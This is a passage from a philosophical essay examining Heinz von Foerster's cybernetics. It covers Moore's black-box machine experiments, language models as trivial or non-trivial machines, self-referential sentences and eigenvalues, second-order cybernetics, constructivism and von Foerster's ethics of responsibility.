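The mathematician Edward Moore had studied the problem in 1956. His experimenter cannot open the machine, only feed it symbols and record the results. Moore assumed that the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and that the machine can get from any state to any other. He proved that a finite experiment can then identify the machine, apart from differences that never affect its behaviour. The limit leaves a finite list of candidates. If two of them behave differently, some series of inputs will show it, so the experimenter tries that series, crosses off at least one candidate and moves on to the next pair.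 Because the machine can get from any state to any other, earlier inputs cannot make it impossible to reach the states where two candidates differ.

For the two-state machine above, seven inputs are enough. The inputs A, A, B, A, A, B, A give the outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Since there are at most two states and A has given both 0 and 1, the output for A shows which state the machine was in. The first two As both give 0, so A leaves that state unchanged. B then gives 1, and the next A gives 1, so B must have switched the state. The last three inputs complete the table for the other state in the same way.

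Von Foerster is right if there is no known limit on the number of states. A machine with more states could give the same seven outputs and then do something unexpected on the eighth, and Moore showed that every finite experiment has this weakness. Even with a known limit, the experiment can take very long. For example, a lock with ten states might output 0 until it receives the right ten letters in a row. With four letters to choose from, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and the experimenter may have to try nearly all of them.

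Brains meet neither of Moore's conditions. Nobody knows a useful limit on the number of their states, and Nizami quotes Ashby's remark that no simple manipulation returns an organism to its state before it learned something. So it is plausible that nobody could work out a brain completely from its behaviour, but neuroscientists can also look inside. Von Foerster used the Ashby story to mock people who claimed to have built a machine that works like the brain, on the grounds that nobody knows how the brain works. That is a good answer to anyone who claims a complete likeness, but it doesn't refute a narrower claim, such as that a program and a person make the same mistakes on a list of syllables.

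### Language models

A language model, the kind of system behind present-day chatbots, fits either of von Foerster's definitions, depending on what one counts as the input. From a given text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and that it always picks the most probable token. Then the same text always leads to the same continuation, and the model is a trivial machine over its whole input. (In practice, small rounding differences on busy servers can disturb this.)

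A user who thinks of each message as the input sees a non-trivial machine. If she begins by asking whether Joe has a sister, the model has no way to tell. If she then types that Ann is the sister of Joe and asks again, the reply is yes. The same question has produced two different replies because the chat program sends the model the earlier messages along with the new one. If h is the conversation so far and x is the new message, then

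reply = f(h, x)

next h = h, followed by x and the reply.

The function f and the rule for extending h never change. These are the two trivial machines that Nizami describes, with the transcript as the internal state.

A machine that is trivial by von Foerster's definition can be as hard to predict as a non-trivial one. He considered trivial machines predictable because an observer can write down the output for every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible inputs of a thousand tokens, so nobody could write out the table. Engineers can read every weight in the model and still can't reliably tell what it will do with a new text unless they run it.

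Training is different, because each batch of text changes the weights and so affects how the model responds to later batches. Timo Honkela made a similar point in the 2005 memorial volume about an earlier kind of neural network. According to Riegler, he suggested that the self-organising map, which can arrange a huge collection of documents for searching, is a non-trivial machine.

The 1970 paper's claims about what machines can do are now out of date. Von Foerster wrote that documents yield information only to a human mind, but language models answer questions about documents, including questions whose answers no single document states. His hammer could not find a nail for itself, but an AI agent given a vague complaint about a piece of software can now locate the fault and work out what would count as a repair. He did allow that computers might one day write their own memoirs, but he thought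 someone would first have to solve "some unsolved epistemological problems". Engineers have since built systems that write fluent accounts of their own work without solving those problems.

These abilities don't settle whether the mental words describe the machines well. The repair is equally good whether the agent had a problem or only the programmer did. A model that answers correctly about Ann and Joe does what Jim could do, but whether it knows that Ann is Joe's sister depends on what knowing is, which another correct answer won't settle. Lee and Steffen (2025), in *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*, avoid this question by defining artificial intelligence as machine behaviour that resembles human behaviour and that people would generally take as a sign of intelligence. This is a sensible working definition, and it makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine.

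Language models fit von Foerster's account of memory better than the computers of 1970 did. A model has no separate store for the facts it learned in training. The same weights contribute to its facts, grammar and arithmetic, much as he said of "the whole system", and it reconstructs what it has learned instead of playing it back, sometimes with errors that sound confident. Yet many chatbots also save notes about the user in a file. This is a record in his sense, but engineers have again called it "memory".

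Researchers also still draw on machines to explain the brain. Lee and Steffen find it remarkable that reasoning appears to emerge from predicting tokens. They take this to suggest that the human brain may be fundamentally a prediction engine, and that logic may be just a mechanism that improves its predictions. Von Foerster might have liked this conclusion, since he held that an organism needs to know what to expect and doesn't need to store the past, but he would have objected to inferring it from language models. The success of language models shows that a system trained to predict can produce what looks like reasoning, but only studies of brains can show whether brains do it the same way.

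## Self-reference and the place of the observer

People who study the brain use their own brains to do it, and von Foerster thought this should change what scientists expect of a theory. He was interested in self-reference, in which a statement, theory or system is among the things it is about. The interview contains a mild example. He explained to Franchi and colleagues why he distrusted disciplines by describing the household he grew up in, which made him part of the explanation. In his lecture on ethics to family therapists in Paris, he argued for doing something similar in science.

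### A theory that covers its author

Von Foerster told the therapists that scientists follow a principle of objectivity, which keeps the observer's properties out of the description of what he observes. He thought this made no sense, because observing and describing are properties of the observer, and without them there would be no description. He believed that scientists kept to the principle because they feared that paradoxes might arise if observers appeared in their own theories.

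Von Foerster's main example was the brain. Physicians and philosophers had proposed theories of the brain since Aristotle, but he credited the cyberneticians with noticing that it takes a brain to write such a theory. A complete theory of the brain therefore has to account for how a brain could write it.

This is right, but the requirement is weaker than it seems. A physiologist's theory of digestion applies to her own digestion without treating her as a special case. A complete theory of the brain would likewise explain how people, including its author, form and test hypotheses. Nobody has such a theory, but that doesn't suggest a logical obstacle.

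His attack on objectivity is weaker, because leaving the observer out of a description is different from doing without an observer. Someone has to draw a map of Vienna, but the map doesn't have to show who drew it. When the observer does affect the result, scientists often describe him too. In the 1820s the astronomer Friedrich Bessel found that experienced observers could differ by about a second when timing the same star as it crossed a wire in the telescope. Astronomers began to measure these personal differences and correct for them. They studied the observer to get a result that did not depend on him, which is closer to what most scientists mean by objectivity. Von Foerster admitted that he was presenting the principle of objectivity "in its most brutal form".

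### A sentence that counts its own letters

Von Foerster had the liar paradox in mind. His example was "I am a liar", but "This sentence is false" is a better version because liars sometimes tell the truth. If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so anyone trying to work out its truth value goes back and forth forever. Bertrand Russell kept such sentences out of logic with his theory of types, which bars a statement from referring to itself.

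Russell's ban also excludes sentences that cause no trouble. In a 1976 paper for the eightieth birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget, von Foerster considered the sentence "This sentence has … letters" and asked which number words would make it true. The other words have 22 letters, so the number n has to satisfy

n = 22 + the number of letters in the name of n.

"Thirty-one" has nine letters and "thirty-three" has eleven, so both are correct.

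One can also find these answers by writing any number in the gap, counting the letters and correcting the number. With "ten", the sentence has 25 letters. With "twenty-five" it has 32, with "thirty-two" it has 31, and with "thirty-one" it still has 31, so the count stops changing. Starting from "three" gives 27 and then 33, where the count stays.

Von Foerster used the word "eigenvalue" for a value that an operation leaves unchanged. (Mathematicians usually call this a fixed point and use "eigenvalue" for a related idea in linear algebra.) Another of his examples is the operation "divide by two and add one". Repeated from 4, it gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on; repeated from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each step halves the distance to 2, so both sequences approach 2, and after enough steps the result no longer shows where the sequence began.

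Not every operation has an eigenvalue. Von Foerster tried two other wordings of the sentence and found that one had a single solution and the other had none. Recounting from "ten" shows what happens in each case:

| Wording | Letters without the number | Counts, starting from "ten" | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence has … letters | 22 | 25, 32, 31, 31, … | 31 and 33 |
| This sentence consists of … letters | 29 | 32, 38, 40, 34, 39, 39, … | 39 |
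| This sentence is composed of … letters | 31 | 34, 41, 39, 41, 39, … | none |

The last sentence alternates between 41 and 39, just as the liar sentence alternates between true and false. All three sentences refer to themselves, so self-reference alone can't cause the alternation. Whether such a sentence settles on one value depends on the particular operation, so each case has to be checked.

A theory that includes its author might be contradictory, but logic gives no general reason to expect it. In a 1979 paper, von Foerster asked whether a theory of the observer would bring back the liar paradox, and answered "Yes and No!" He pointed to a calculus by Varela that allows self-referring expressions and gives them a third value alongside the usual two.

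### Objects as eigenvalues

The paper for Piaget was mainly about perception. An animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. If M is the rule that leads from a sensation s to a movement, and S is the rule that leads from a movement to the next sensation, then

next s = S(M(s)).

This is a feedback loop, and like the letter count it may settle. Suppose someone reaches for a cup in the dark. Her fingers close, the pressure on them changes, and she adjusts her grip until further adjustments make no difference. Von Foerster proposed that an object such as the cup is a "token", or sign, for a stable pattern of behaviour like this one. He contrasted this with the usual picture, in which the object is simply there and the observer receives it. Choe (2007), in *Objects*, a lecture for computing students, explains this as a contrast between feedback and feedforward.

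The proposal has real attractions. It suggests how an infant with no idea of a cup could come to treat a stream of changing sensations as one lasting thing. It also explains why different observers might live among different objects. A brick wall is solid to a person, but a neutrino passes straight through it, so, as the mathematician Kauffman, in *Eigenforms*, puts it, the wall would not be an eigenform for the neutrino. ("Eigenform" is the same idea extended from numbers to shapes and patterns.)

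### Observed and observing systems

Von Foerster traced his interest in the observer to Margaret Mead, whom he knew from the Macy conferences. In 1968 he published an address she had given to the American Society for Cybernetics. When he sent her the transcript and asked for a title, she did not answer his letter or telegram, and her museum told him she was away in the Pacific. He was struck that she had spoken "about cybernetics in a cybernetical way", so he called the address "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". The title probably reflects his interests more than hers. Mead had made the practical proposal that a society devoted to feedback and organisation should apply those ideas to running itself.

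He later called this approach second-order cybernetics. His shortest definition was that first-order cybernetics deals with "observed systems" and second-order cybernetics with "observing systems". For the heater, a first-order cybernetician asks how the thermostat keeps the room at twenty degrees. A second-order cybernetician also asks who chose twenty degrees, and why anyone describes the thermostat as having a goal. Von Foerster's example was the question "What is the purpose of 'purpose'?" He answered that the word saves us from describing every movement. People tie their shoelaces in thousands of ways, but if we know what they are trying to do, we can predict that the laces will end up tied.

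When Yveline Rey, who interviewed von Foerster in Paris, asked him about third-order cybernetics, he said it would add nothing new, because someone who reflects on her own reflecting has already closed the circle and another level would only repeat the step.

Second-order questions are often worth asking, especially about people. Von Foerster mentioned the judges who try to list the properties that make a picture obscene. He said that if Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. A person can ask who set the thermostat and still accept that the room has a temperature, but von Foerster wanted to go further than questions of that kind.

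### Does the observer make the world?

The stronger claim is constructivism, the view that observers construct the reality they know. Von Foerster's *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995) includes a "Constructivist Postulate": "Experience is the cause, the world is the consequence." The "Realist Postulate" that follows it reverses cause and consequence. A cybernetician should find both unsatisfactory, since in each, causation runs in only one direction. In a feedback loop, the world would shape experience, and experience would guide actions that change the world.

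At a symposium on order and disorder, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram told von Foerster that he agreed with everything he had said, but wondered why things happened in his laboratory that surprised him. Von Foerster replied, "you even invent your surprises." The answer is charming but weak. Pribram could be surprised only because he had expectations, and those were his own, but he did not choose the result that contradicted them. If he had invented both, it is hard to see why they should ever disagree.

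Von Foerster had just argued at the same symposium that order is an invention because it depends on language. One of his examples was a row of digits that begins 8, 5, 4, 9, 1. It looks random until an English speaker spells out the names (eight, five, four, nine, one) and sees that they are in alphabetical order. A German speaker would not find that order. But people chose only the language. Given English spelling and the alphabet, "five" comes before "four" whatever anyone would prefer. Von Foerster likewise chose the wording of the letter sentence, but then had to find out that 31 and 33 fit.

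His equation for perception raises the same problem. The rule M, from sensation to movement, may belong entirely to the animal, but S does not. When someone closes her fingers around a cup, the change in pressure on them depends on the cup. A wider cup gives a different S, and her grip settles somewhere else. She knows about S only through more sensations, as a constructivist could reply, but this limits what she can know about the cup and doesn't show that she made it. Kauffman, who admires the paper, is more careful. He writes that von Foerster's idea does not deny "an underlying reality", and that nobody can walk through a brick wall by thinking about it differently.

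A related charge is solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists. *On the cybernetics of fixed points* concedes that the claim that observers create the worlds they perceive looks at first like solipsism and then like a tautology, since nobody else could have my sensations for me. Von Foerster rejected solipsism with his "principle of relativity", which discards a hypothesis that holds for A and for B separately but not for both together. You and I could each believe that we are the only real person, but we could not both be right. The principle works only for someone who already accepts that another person exists. He recognised this in *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), where he said that logic does not compel anyone to adopt the principle.

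Von Foerster also modelled two observers mathematically, using a function that raises e to the cosine of a number in radians. The function turns 0.4643 into about 2.4452, and 2.4452 back into 0.4643. He compared this pair to two people whose stable behaviours each produce the other's. It is a nice image of people who have learned to work together, but it can't show that there are two people, because the model assumes both from the start.

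### What the mathematics can show

Von Foerster wrote that he had made his point about objects only "suggestively", and that with more time and space he could have made it rigorously. His argument has some serious gaps. He claimed that eigenvalues are always discrete, or separate from one another, which would help explain why we see distinct objects instead of a blur. But the operation "remove any minus sign" leaves every positive number unchanged, and those numbers form a continuous line. Other operations, such as recounting the third letter sentence, never reach a stable value.

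Kauffman gives a short proof that every operation has a fixed point after all. Let F be any operation and let J be F(F(F(…))), with F applied forever. Applying F once more changes nothing, so F(J) = J. He calls this "a startling magician's trick", and the liar paradox illustrates why. Adding another "not" to the endless expression "not not not …" leaves it unchanged, but the expression is neither true nor false. For the third letter sentence, the trick likewise produces a symbol but no number to write in the gap. Kauffman's example is an infinite nest of boxes, which he says exists only in the imagination.

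The bigger gap is that von Foerster never specified the operation for a real animal. A theory of perception would have to describe S and M for, say, a frog catching a fly, and predict which patterns become stable and how long that takes. Without those details, the theory can describe any perception after the fact but can't rule any out. Füllsack and Riegler (2017), in *Thinking in eigenbehaviors as a transdisciplinary approach*, defend the idea and report that researchers have applied it in fields from the formal sciences to the humanities. They concede, however, that there is still no common method more than forty years after the original paper.

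### Is constructivism true?

Constructivism also has a problem with self-reference. If von Foerster discovered that people invent reality, then people discover at least one thing. If he invented that idea, others may prefer a different invention. His maxim that truth is "the invention of a liar" raises the same problem.

He had a consistent reply available. In the Paris lecture he said that people decide, usually without noticing, whether to see themselves as discoverers or inventors, and that no argument can settle the matter because any justification rests on another decision of the same kind. Constructivism is then a position he chose, and he can recommend it without claiming to have proved it. But if the question of discovery or invention has no answer, he has to give up his stronger statements. He had told the symposium on order that he would settle the question "once and for all", and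 in the 1979 paper he called the claim to objectivity "nonsense".

Von Foerster's reason for the choice seems to have been moral. He told the therapists about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh, on the street between the Jewish and Arab quarters, and listened to the very different views of the children on both sides. When von Foerster asked who was right, the friend said that both were, and that the problem was trust, not truth. This is good advice for neighbours who disagree about religion, but trust usually depends on truth too, since people stop trusting a neighbour whose statements keep turning out to be false.

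### From the observer to responsibility

The lecture's argument about ethics begins with arithmetic. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two is a decidable question, because the rules settle it. Some decidable questions take much longer to answer, and von Foerster's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had proved when he spoke; Andrew Wiles's proof appeared in 1995. In his view, people do not really decide such questions, because the framework already determines the answers. He concluded that "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Where no rule forces an answer, we are free to choose and responsible for our choice.

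Von Foerster thought people avoid this responsibility in several ways. In a hierarchy, everyone can claim to have been following orders. Politicians say they had no choice. Scientists appeal to objectivity, which in his view reduces the observer to a copying machine. He complained that journal editors change "I observed that" to "It can be observed that", although "it" cannot observe anything or be responsible.

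Von Foerster's argument conflates different kinds of undecidable question. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system such as Russell's contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it, though a mathematician may still be able to settle such a statement in a stronger system. Von Foerster also counted the origin of the universe as undecidable, because nobody witnessed it and people give many different answers. But evidence can rule out some explanations of an event nobody witnessed, as it has for the extinction of the dinosaurs, and he mentioned in the same passage that radio antennas can pick up the remnants of the Big Bang. His argument fits questions about what to value, or what kind of person to be, much better.

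Even for those questions, the absence of a rule doesn't guarantee freedom, because habit or fear may settle the answer. People are also responsible for many things that rules do decide. An engineer who gets a sum wrong is responsible for the bridge, although she had no choice about the correct total. Objectivity can also make responsibility harder to escape. A drug company whose own trial shows that a medicine harms patients can't excuse itself by saying it constructed a different reality. A realist can therefore agree with everything von Foerster said about people who use orders to avoid responsibility.

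It does follow, more narrowly, that people who choose a category or a purpose can't blame the world for their choice. Von Foerster's best example is the expert who declares a murderer insane. The evidence about the man may be objective, but people decided where to draw the line between sane and insane, and the expert decided how to apply it in a case that could go either way. Both the expert and the court that relies on that judgment are responsible for it.

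The lecture also contains von Foerster's best-known rule, "always try to act so as to increase the number of choices". Its imperative form fits badly with his distinction between moral codes, in which people tell others "Thou shalt", and ethics, in which a person says only "I shall". A note to the online edition of the *Anthology* reports that he later changed the rule to "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices". He had already put it in the first person at the symposium on order. The first-person wording removes the inconsistency, but it also turns the rule into a personal resolution that nothing in his argument obliges anyone else to adopt.

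The rule is also hard to apply. A smoker who wants to quit may throw away her cigarettes so that she has one fewer choice tonight. Von Foerster could answer that she will have more choices later if she stays healthy, but then she needs a way to compare tonight's choices with those she will have in twenty years, and counting them won't be enough.
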